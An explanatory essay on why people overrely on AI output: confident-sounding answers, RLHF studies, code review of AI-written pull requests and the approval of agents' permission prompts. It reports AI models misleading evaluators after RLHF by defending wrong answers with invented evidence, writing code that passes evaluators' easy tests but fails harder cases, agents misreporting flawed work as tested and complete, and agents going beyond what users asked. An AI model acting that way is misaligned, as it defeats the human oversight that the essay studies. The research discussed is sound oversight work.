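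Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot count as sensible delegation. Participants had no warning that the model was weak on these questions and got no feedback, so many may have assumed from experience that a chatbot would know about films. Their decision could be reasonable given what they knew, even though the outcome was bad.

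They also suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, which is that the AI may have given people false confidence without changing their threshold. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, anyone who is more than 50% sure should expect to gain by answering. People with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense by their own estimate. People without AI averaged 37.7 but declined only 21% of the questions, so they probably guessed more often than they should have. Marcoccia and colleagues list trust in the AI as one possible mechanism that future experiments should separate from the others.

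But misplaced trust only partly explains why people followed the AI. When people stood to lose a few cents, they asked for less advice and got more answers right, even though they had the same knowledge and the same AI answers available in both conditions. Some of those who followed the AI when nothing was at stake could evidently have done better by thinking a little more or by looking up the answer elsewhere. The experiments did not record whether people looked up answers.

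Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported a similar pattern in 2026 and named it "cognitive surrender". They secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right or wrong. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would decline to answer.

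### Why training may reward a sure tone

Language models learn some of their style from their training text. Further training then adjusts them toward answers that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers use these judgments to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate new answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

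If the people who judge a model's answers prefer a confident tone, the reward model will learn to score that tone higher. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which human raters approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Rathi and colleagues likewise mention people's preference for certain-sounding answers as a possible cause of overconfident wording. Raters can cause this unintentionally if they are short of time and use tone as a clue to quality.

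The way developers test models can also encourage them to answer confidently when they are unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that most leading tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, can reliably answer 60, and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gives about 30 wrong answers but ranks higher, with a score of about 70.

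Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would reduce the guesser's score to 40 and leave the other score at 60. A three-point penalty would make guessing worthwhile only for answers with more than a 75% chance of being right.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. By the usual score, the share of correct answers, the older model is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

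This comparison also shows that developers can train models to decline far more often. But newer models still make things up. Marcoccia and colleagues' examples of invented film details include some from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though six questions chosen to cause errors cannot show how common this is. Higher accuracy alone does not close the gaps that Steyvers and colleagues measured, because a more accurate model may still sound just as sure when it is wrong.

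### Whether training on feedback makes errors harder to see

Wen and colleagues tested a more worrying possibility, that RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. In a 2025 paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, they compared how people judged a model's output on two tasks before and after this training.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

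The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built for the task and the other with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they based the reward only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated how human evaluators would judge, since those in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

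| Task and reward | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but evaluators approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They were also more confident when they accepted wrong outputs.

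The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with consistent but untrue arguments, using selective or invented evidence from the story. The trained programming model wrote code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed on harder cases. Its code was also less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Confident wording was not the main reason evaluators missed these errors.

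In 2026, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that the trained question-answering model chose the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. The cause appeared to be in the code, which cut each story so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model received none of the story.

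A model in that position cannot learn to give correct answers, because it lacks the facts and the reward model cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Training can only make its arguments sound more convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the experiment does not show what ordinary RLHF does, because developers would normally take care to avoid such a setup. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions.

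They then reran one of the three experiments, the one with questions and the general reward. With the original setup, the reward rose during training but accuracy did not, much as Wen and colleagues had found. After they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

In another run, they kept the newer model and the other changes but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed near guessing, which confirms that the missing text mattered a great deal. But the original pattern, in which the reward rises as accuracy falls, did not return, so the missing text cannot be its only cause. The change of model or the added reasoning must also have contributed.

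In the only reply the critics report, Wen and colleagues say they limited the information by design, because human evaluators in real settings also lack the full picture. The first author told the critics that judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics answer that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the paper never mentions the restriction.

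Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat any of the work with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, so Wen and colleagues' measurements still show how often evaluators accepted those particular outputs. The critique undermines the claim that standard training produces such outputs, at least to the extent reported. The critics accept that training a model on human approval gives it an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

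The programming result is the least weakened of the three and the closest to a code reviewer's work. The reward depended on running the code, so a program had to work at least partly to be rewarded. But passing two easy tests was enough, and the evaluators tended to try the same kind of test, much as the programmer in the shop example might overlook the same case as the agent.

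## Reviewing code written by AI

In the shop example, suppose the programmer does wonder what happens when a customer enters a discount code twice, and sends the change back. The agent submits a second version with a new description: "Each discount code now works only once per order. All tests pass, including a new test that enters the same code twice." This is the main function:

```python
def apply_discount(order, code):
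    """Apply a discount code. Each code works once per order."""
    clean_code = code.strip().upper()
    discount = find_discount(clean_code)

    if discount is None or discount.has_expired():
        raise DiscountError("This code is not valid.")
    if code in order.used_codes:
        raise DiscountError("You have already used this code.")

    order.total = max(0, order.total - discount.amount)
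    order.used_codes.add(clean_code)
```

The third line removes stray spaces from what the customer typed and puts it in capitals, so "save10" becomes "SAVE10". The last line records this version as used, but the check for repeated codes looks for exactly what the customer typed. It therefore rejects a second "SAVE10" with an error message but accepts a second "save10", and a customer can keep entering "save10" for more discounts until the order is free. The agent's new test enters the code in capitals, so it passes.

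Changing `code` to `clean_code` in one line fixes the bug, but a reviewer has little reason to look closely at that line. The names are clear, the comment at the top states the right rule, and the new test seems to address the concern that held up the first version.

### Why AI-written code is hard to review

Untidy code can be a sign that its author was in a hurry or did not understand the problem. A language model uses clear names and a conventional structure whether or not the logic is right, so tidiness is weak evidence that its code works. Reviewing this code is much like listening to a colleague who sounds sure about every answer.

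In a 2024 study, Samia Kabir and colleagues checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found wrong information in 52% of them. People who read a sample of the answers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. In a 2023 study by Neil Perry and colleagues, 47 people did programming tasks related to security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that their code was secure. The models in both studies are now far out of date, and neither study was about reviewing pull requests.

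Reviewers still complain about code that looks right but isn't. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI. Asked what makes these pull requests harder to approve than ones written by people, 158 of 225 respondents described them as harder. Of those 158, 29% mentioned plausible code with hidden errors, and 41% said the AI lacked knowledge of the project, such as its business rules or past design decisions.

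Another 30% said it was unclear what the author intended or whether anyone understood the change. If a colleague had written the discount function, the reviewer could ask why the check uses `code`, and the colleague might see the mistake at once or give a reason for the choice. An agent can also explain the code when asked, but its explanation may be as plausible and as wrong as the code. One game developer in an eye-tracking study said that strangely complex code from a person suggests the person had some reason for the effort, while the same code from an AI just looks strange.

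Reviewers also face a large volume of AI-written code. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that 78% of practitioners had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Both of Rahman's papers describe 239 usable responses out of 261, with the same mix of countries and experience, so they almost certainly draw on a single survey and are not independent evidence.

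Having more changes to review could let more bugs through, even if the programmer works just as hard and the agent's code gets no worse. Suppose a programmer has five hours a week for reviews, one change in ten contains a bug, and finding a bug takes 20 minutes of reading on average. With 10 changes a week, the programmer has 30 minutes for each and, under the search formula that Lijo used, misses 22% of the bugs, or about 2 in ten weeks. With 30 changes a week, the programmer has 10 minutes for each and misses 61%, or about 18 in ten weeks. The programmer therefore misses about eight times as many bugs when there are three times as many changes.

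None of the code-review experiments described below varied the number of changes a reviewer had to check. Having many changes to check is a likely cause of missed bugs, but the argument for this is based on arithmetic and reviewers' own reports.

### Complex code

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 developers to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision to one piece of code. Code review websites such as GitHub let people suggest such revisions for others to accept with a click. The surrounding code was either simple or complex, the revision was either correct or incorrect, and a label attributed it to either a person or an AI system.

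Developers accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistical evidence that the label affected developers' decisions or changed the effect of complexity. Labels could still have an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

Singh and colleagues expected complexity to matter because it tires people and leaves them less certain, which could make them rely on the suggestion they were shown. That would be automation bias, at least when the suggestion comes from an AI system. But errors are also harder to see in complex code. Every developer judged a proposed revision, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made the same mistake if they had worked out the revision themselves.

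Complexity may therefore have made reviewers more lenient, less able to tell correct code from faulty code, or both. Lenient reviewers need a reason to be stricter, but reviewers who cannot follow the code need simpler code or more time.

This finding matters more if AI systems write needlessly complex code, and some signs suggest they do. In Rahman's survey, 27% of those who found AI-authored pull requests harder to approve complained of unnecessary complexity, duplication or code that would be hard to maintain. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that when developers adopted AI agents' suggestions on pull requests, the size and complexity of the code increased significantly more than when they adopted human reviewers' suggestions. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that studies disagree on whether AI-authored pull requests are larger than human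 ones or smaller and more focused.

### What a provenance label changes

Provenance labels, which show whether a person or an AI system produced something, can change how reviewers spend their time even if they don't change what reviewers decide. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the original code before ChatGPT existed. The researchers labeled certain passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

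Participants looked at passages for longer when the passages had the label. The label added about 5 seconds for a six-line passage that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. It made hardly any difference for very short passages. On the logarithmic scale of the researchers' statistical model, the label's effect on viewing time was 0.33 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.56), so an effect of zero is unlikely.

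Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label's effect on this distance was close to zero (0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10). The researchers conclude that participants spent more time on labeled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, although many said they had been more thorough.

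That conclusion depends on what counts as thorough. A reviewer who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length as one who reads it once, but many people would consider rereading more thorough. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. In their review, 14 participants said they used the prompt, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. Comparing the two may account for part of the extra time, so a label that said only "AI-generated" might have had a smaller effect.

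The experiment cannot show whether the extra time was useful. The researchers planted faults in every file to make the task realistic, but they did not score whether participants found them.

Tang and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence that it can help reviewers to know that AI wrote the code. In their laboratory study, 28 students checked and repaired short fragments of AI-generated code, and only some were told its source. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), those who knew searched and verified more, which gave them more evidence to use in their repairs but also increased their mental workload. Reviewers who can make this extra effort for a few lines may not be able to sustain it through a day of long pull requests. And if every change is labeled as AI-generated, the label no longer helps reviewers decide which changes to check more closely.

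### Choosing between two patches

People may also decide which code they prefer based on who they are told wrote it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested this with 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Participants read about four real security flaws in Java programs and, for each flaw, chose the better of two patches (small changes that fix a problem). The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and an AI system the other, and let them choose again. AI systems had actually written both patches in each pair, one by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

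The analysis used the 93 valid responses, from 79 students and all 14 professionals. The table shows how often participants switched patches after learning who had supposedly written the one they chose.

| | Told that a person wrote it | Told that an AI system wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6%) | 30 of 158 (19%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| **All** | **12 of 186 (6%)** | **32 of 186 (17%)** |

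The odds of switching were about three times as high when participants believed that their first choice came from an AI system, a statistically significant difference. It came entirely from the students. The professionals showed no difference, but they switched only four times, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference among them. The significance test treated all 372 decisions as independent, although each person made four, so the result is probably a little less certain than it appears.

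Most participants kept their first choice whatever they heard about its author, and more than 70% of their written explanations did not mention the author. Those who did switch still chose a working patch, because both patches in every pair had passed the relevant tests and the researchers had checked them by hand. The experiment therefore measured which of two good patches people preferred and did not test whether an authorship label affects how well they catch a bad one.

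In a 2020 experiment, Yu Huang and colleagues told 37 students that pull requests came from a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted those attributed to a machine slightly less often. In another experiment that year, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers of supposedly machine-made patches looked less at the code and more at the tests. Both experiments concerned older repair tools, which had a poorer reputation than today's coding agents.

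### What reviewers say they do

In Rahman's survey, 65% of practitioners said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, 24% trusted both equally and 11% trusted the AI-authored ones more. They also described different standards of review.

| | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 53% | 16% |
| Would usually approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41% | 24% |
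| Would usually approve once they have reasoned through all critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Would block approval if they could not verify part of the change in time | 19% | 44% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52% | 65% |
| Step through difficult logic in their heads | 56% | 46% |

These standards would help reviewers catch the bug in the discount function. The tests pass, so a reviewer who relies on them alone will approve the faulty code. A reviewer who also reasons through every critical case might consider lowercase letters.

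But some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Far more respondents said their own reasoning finally satisfied them about AI-authored code than said so about human-authored code, yet fewer said they stepped through its difficult logic in their heads. Half said they applied stricter scrutiny to AI-authored code, but the average number of ways respondents checked it was about the same (2.9, compared with 3.0 for human-authored code). Reviewers may be doing the same number of checks more carefully, or describing how they think they should review. Khojah and colleagues found a similar mismatch between how thorough participants said they were and how their eyes moved.

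The survey also asked how willing people were to accept various kinds of code change without further explanation if the automated tests passed. The gap between human-authored and AI-authored changes was largest for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. When a human had done the refactoring, 52% said they were likely to accept it, compared with 20% when an AI had. Caution is reasonable here because tests can only partly confirm that behavior hasn't changed. Few would accept changes to security-related code without an explanation, whether written by a human (8%) or an AI (5%).

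Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-authored code always came second and asked specifically about human explanation. People with strong opinions about AI code may also have been more likely to take part. The researchers found 3,873 developers' email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, but most of the people they tried to reach did not respond.

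### Merge rates

GitHub records show what people do with AI-written pull requests, rather than what they say they do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. Five coding agents had written 9,428 of them.

| Agent | Closed pull requests | Merged |
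|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |
| **All five** | **9,428** | **77%** |

Maintainers merged about 85% of people's own pull requests. They turned down AI-authored changes somewhat more often overall, which fits the lower trust that reviewers report. But the agents' overall merge rate depends heavily on Codex, which wrote nearly two thirds of their pull requests. Codex had a higher merge rate than people, while the other agents' combined rate was 55%.

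The agents also worked on different projects and tasks. When Mazloomzadeh and colleagues accounted for differences between projects, Claude Code had the highest estimated merge rate, though its lead over Codex was not statistically significant. Documentation was the agents' most common task, and a maintainer takes less risk by accepting a corrected manual page than a new payment system. Agents have also improved a great deal since the period the data covers.

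Researchers disagree about whether pull requests from AI agents are accepted less often than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* lists studies that found lower acceptance rates for agents, and others that found higher rates for Claude and Codex. Many of these studies use the same public dataset, AIDev, but reach opposite conclusions depending on which agents and projects they include.

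Like any approval rate, a merge rate cannot show whether reviewers overrely on AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that other AI systems do a substantial part of the reviewing when there is any. People who take part often steer the agent instead of independently checking its code. The paper also cites Zhong and colleagues, who examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny or code that needed more fixing.

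Outcomes after a merge are more informative. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, and checked which changes were later found to have introduced a bug. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to have introduced one, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant. Reviewers of these projects evidently did not let through a large amount of defective AI code. However, the comparison misses undiscovered bugs, and the agents' simpler tasks may have given them fewer chances to introduce bugs.

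### Preference for machines or too little checking

None of the experiments described here found that programmers accept more code when they believe an AI system wrote it. They would be expected to accept more if they favored AI output because of its source. Singh and colleagues did not find evidence that source labels had an effect, and the students in the experiments by Iannone and by Yu Huang tended to favor code they thought a person had written. Most practitioners in Rahman's survey say they trust code less when AI wrote it.

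Developers also turn down many AI suggestions during code review. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted a larger share of code suggestions from human reviewers than from AI agents, by 39.9 percentage points. In a sample of AI suggestions that developers did not adopt, the most common reason was that the suggested code was wrong (29%). The human and AI suggestions differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the source, but developers don't appear to be deferring to AI here.

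The evidence fits better with the idea that people use a ready-made answer instead of checking, particularly when checking is hard. The effect of complexity in Singh and colleagues' experiment supports this, as does a study by Tufano and colleagues (2024), *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, in which 29 experts reviewed programs either on their own or starting from an AI-written review. Experts with the AI review concentrated on the places it flagged and were less inclined to search the rest of the code. They found more minor problems but did not find a greater number of severe ones.

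Programmers can rely too much on an AI reviewer even if they do not trust it. Its list of possible problems gives them somewhere to start, and after working through it, they may feel that they have reviewed the program. Similarly, the students in Skitka's flight simulation left the monitoring to an aid whose accuracy they underestimated.

The evidence is still incomplete. Tufano and colleagues compared reviewers with and without AI help, but the help was an AI-written review, and reviewers might treat AI-written code differently. For pull requests, a comparison group without AI output is hard to arrange because there is nothing to review until somebody has written the code. Researchers could approximate one by asking one group to list the cases a change must handle before seeing it, and having another group start with the agent's version. If the first group caught more of the missing cases,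 that would suggest seeing a finished answer narrows what reviewers think to check.

If reviewers check too little because the code is complex and there is too much of it, labeling it as AI-written will not by itself give them the time they need. The label might even lead them to reject more AI-written code, including good changes.

### Whether a confident description matters

None of these experiments tested whether reviewers judge the same code differently when its description is confident rather than hesitant. The idea that words like "complete and tested" lead programmers to approve bugs is therefore an inference from other settings, such as Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing game and the experiments on chatbots' answers to factual questions. This inference is plausible, but the effect could be weaker in code review because reviewers can read and run the code, and many have seen an agent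 describe broken work as finished.

The survey gives some reason to expect a weaker effect. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners to rank eight review activities by how much time they spent on each. Working out the purpose of a change from its description had an average rank of 3.0 for human-authored pull requests and 4.0 for AI-authored ones, so it took up relatively less of their time when they reviewed AI-authored code. One respondent said they trusted only the code, not the evidence a language model supplied with it, because the models tend to be too optimistic.

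Descriptions do affect whether a change gets any attention, though. When asked what makes them postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request, 65% of practitioners chose a vague or generic description, the most common answer. A specific, confident description may therefore keep a pull request from being postponed or skipped, whether or not the code is right. Comments inside the code can also influence reviewers. In Iannone and colleagues' experiment, 82% of participants said that the comments in the patches had influenced their choices, and the comment at the top of the discount function states a rule that the function does not follow.

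In the closest experiment, reported in *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six patches to a Java program for drawing charts. Each patch was labeled as high or low priority and as the work of either a senior developer who charged $100 an hour or a less experienced one who charged $40. The code was the same whichever label it had.

Students distributed their attention differently depending on whether a patch was labeled as the work of a senior or junior author, but their performance did not differ significantly. They spent longer on patches labeled high-priority and rated them as better quality, but were no more likely to accept them. Most did not think that either label had influenced them. If confident wording works similarly, it might affect how reviewers read and judge a change without altering many decisions. But seniority and priority are not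 the same as confidence, and an experiment with 37 students could be too small to detect a moderate effect on decisions.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show programmers the discount function with one of three descriptions: "Each code definitely works only once per order," "I think each code works only once per order, but I'm not sure," or "I have only tested codes typed in capitals." Programmers would probably catch the bug most often with the third, because it shows them where to look. To measure the effect of confidence, researchers would have to compare the first two. They would also need to include correct versions of the function, to see whether the hesitant wording helped programmers find the bug or just made them reject more code.

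## Approving an AI agent's actions

A reviewer sees a pull request after the agent has finished its work, but many agents also ask for approval while they work. A permission prompt is an AI agent's request for a person's approval before it takes an action. While fixing the discount function, the shop's agent might ask to run the tests, install a software package and delete some files, waiting each time for the programmer's answer.

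Suppose an AI agent working on a shop's software asks for approval to run `rm -r tmp/orders`, which deletes leftover test data. An hour and 40 harmless requests later, it asks to run `rm -r data/orders`, which deletes the shop's real order records. The commands look almost the same. A programmer who approves a faulty pull request may still catch the bug before customers use the code, but the deletion happens immediately and may be permanent.

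A pull request also gives the reviewer more information than most permission prompts do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, with less information than a plan or a diff. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) adds that prompts show commands but not their effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. The paper analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports involving both.

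Programmers usually see these prompts in the middle of other work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, see dozens or hundreds of them a day and approve 97%. This rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

### Anthropic's experiment

To test whether people catch an AI agent's dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

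Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The table is calculated from the totals and disagreements that the company reports.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | **937 (89%)** | **116 (11%)** | **1,053** |

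The testers added very little to the automated check. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same.

### How much the experiment can show

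Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default for most of its Claude Code plans, so it had an interest in the result. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a small bias to explain, but the testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects and a bad approval could not destroy anything they cared about. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, people followed AI advice less when mistakes cost them even a few cents.

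The company also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, as users reject 3% of all prompts in ordinary use, d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they could tell harmful commands from harmless ones to some extent but were very lenient. If they rejected 13.6% of harmless commands too, d′ would be zero, no better than guessing. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes much research on sustained attention for the same omission.

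Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, so it did not catch dangerous commands by blocking nearly everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that people review changes to such systems themselves. Willison (2026) agrees in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant prompts wear people out, but points out that the check let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

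*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an independent experiment, measured both rates for people and found much better performance. In it, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant during a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

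Yan's participants had an easier job in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and participants had no other work to do. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. They also did not work in the software industry, and the unwanted actions were often mild. Most people (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but few (21%) let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Because the two experiments differ in so many ways, they cannot show how much any one difference matters, but the 13.6% figure clearly does not apply to every kind of permission prompt.

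### Whether testers grew less careful

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early figure of 17% and the late figure of 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of that command at random, so the fall may not mean that people pay less attention as a session goes on.

Suppose the dangerous command always appeared after half an hour. Testers who read slowly might have answered 20 prompts by then, and those who clicked quickly might have answered 60. Suppose also that slow readers stop 20% of dangerous commands and fast clickers stop 4%, however many prompts they have answered. If slow readers make up 80% of the testers who saw the command after few prompts and 5% of those who saw it after many, the first group will stop about 17% of dangerous commands and the second about 5%, even though nobody's attention has changed.

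Placing the dangerous command at a random position would remove most of this problem, but not all of it if some sessions ended before the 50th prompt. The late group would then contain only testers with long sessions, who might differ from the rest. A fair comparison would include only testers who reached the 50th prompt and randomly assign each to see the dangerous command before or after it. Unless the vendor did something similar, the decline is plausible but unproven.

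Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

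### Prompts and plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The higher rejection rate for plans is evidence against a general tendency to defer to AI.

Plans and prompts differ in too many ways for the rejection rates to show that people review plans properly and prompts carelessly. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, comes before the work begins and appears far less often than a prompt. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A programmer might reject a safe plan for discount codes because it would apply the discount after shipping costs instead of before. Perhaps 39% of plans need changes and only 3% of commands do, in which case people could be reviewing both equally well. The users who ask for plans may also be more careful than those who don't.

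Researchers could isolate the effect of the format by showing the same set of actions, some of them harmful, to some programmers as a single plan and to others as separate prompts. If the programmers who saw the plan caught more of the harmful actions without rejecting more of the harmless ones, the format would explain the difference. To find out why it helped, researchers would still have to vary the number of decisions and the amount of explanation separately.

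### Long watches and rare targets

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists found that people miss rare events, particularly during long periods of monitoring. People detect fewer of these events as time passes, a decline called the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more signs of submarines the longer their watches went on, and the Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem.

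In a study published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second and report whenever it skipped a step. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so only 1% of its movements were targets. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

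Researchers still disagree about why people miss more the longer they monitor something. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of work and describe several possible causes. People may get worse at telling targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity), or they may need more evidence before reporting a target (a higher threshold). They may also look away or daydream for a while, which reduces both hits and false alarms. The National Academies' chapter concludes that the threshold often changes while sensitivity does not, except in very demanding tasks.

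The skip in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. The vigilance decrement (the decline in detection over time) is also less reliable outside simple tasks. A report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, cites a critic who noted that the decrement never appeared in close simulations of radar search.

The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, is a closer match. It occurs even when the image stays in view. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport security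 officers and drivers, and has proved hard to reduce.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that earlier research attributes the effect mainly to a change in people's threshold for reporting a target, with little change in sensitivity. A leading model adds a second threshold, which sets how long a person searches before giving up. Several studies found a stronger effect when people learned after each image whether they had been right, apparently because this taught them how rare targets were. Users of coding agents may similarly learn that harmful commands are rare each time they approve a command and nothing goes wrong.

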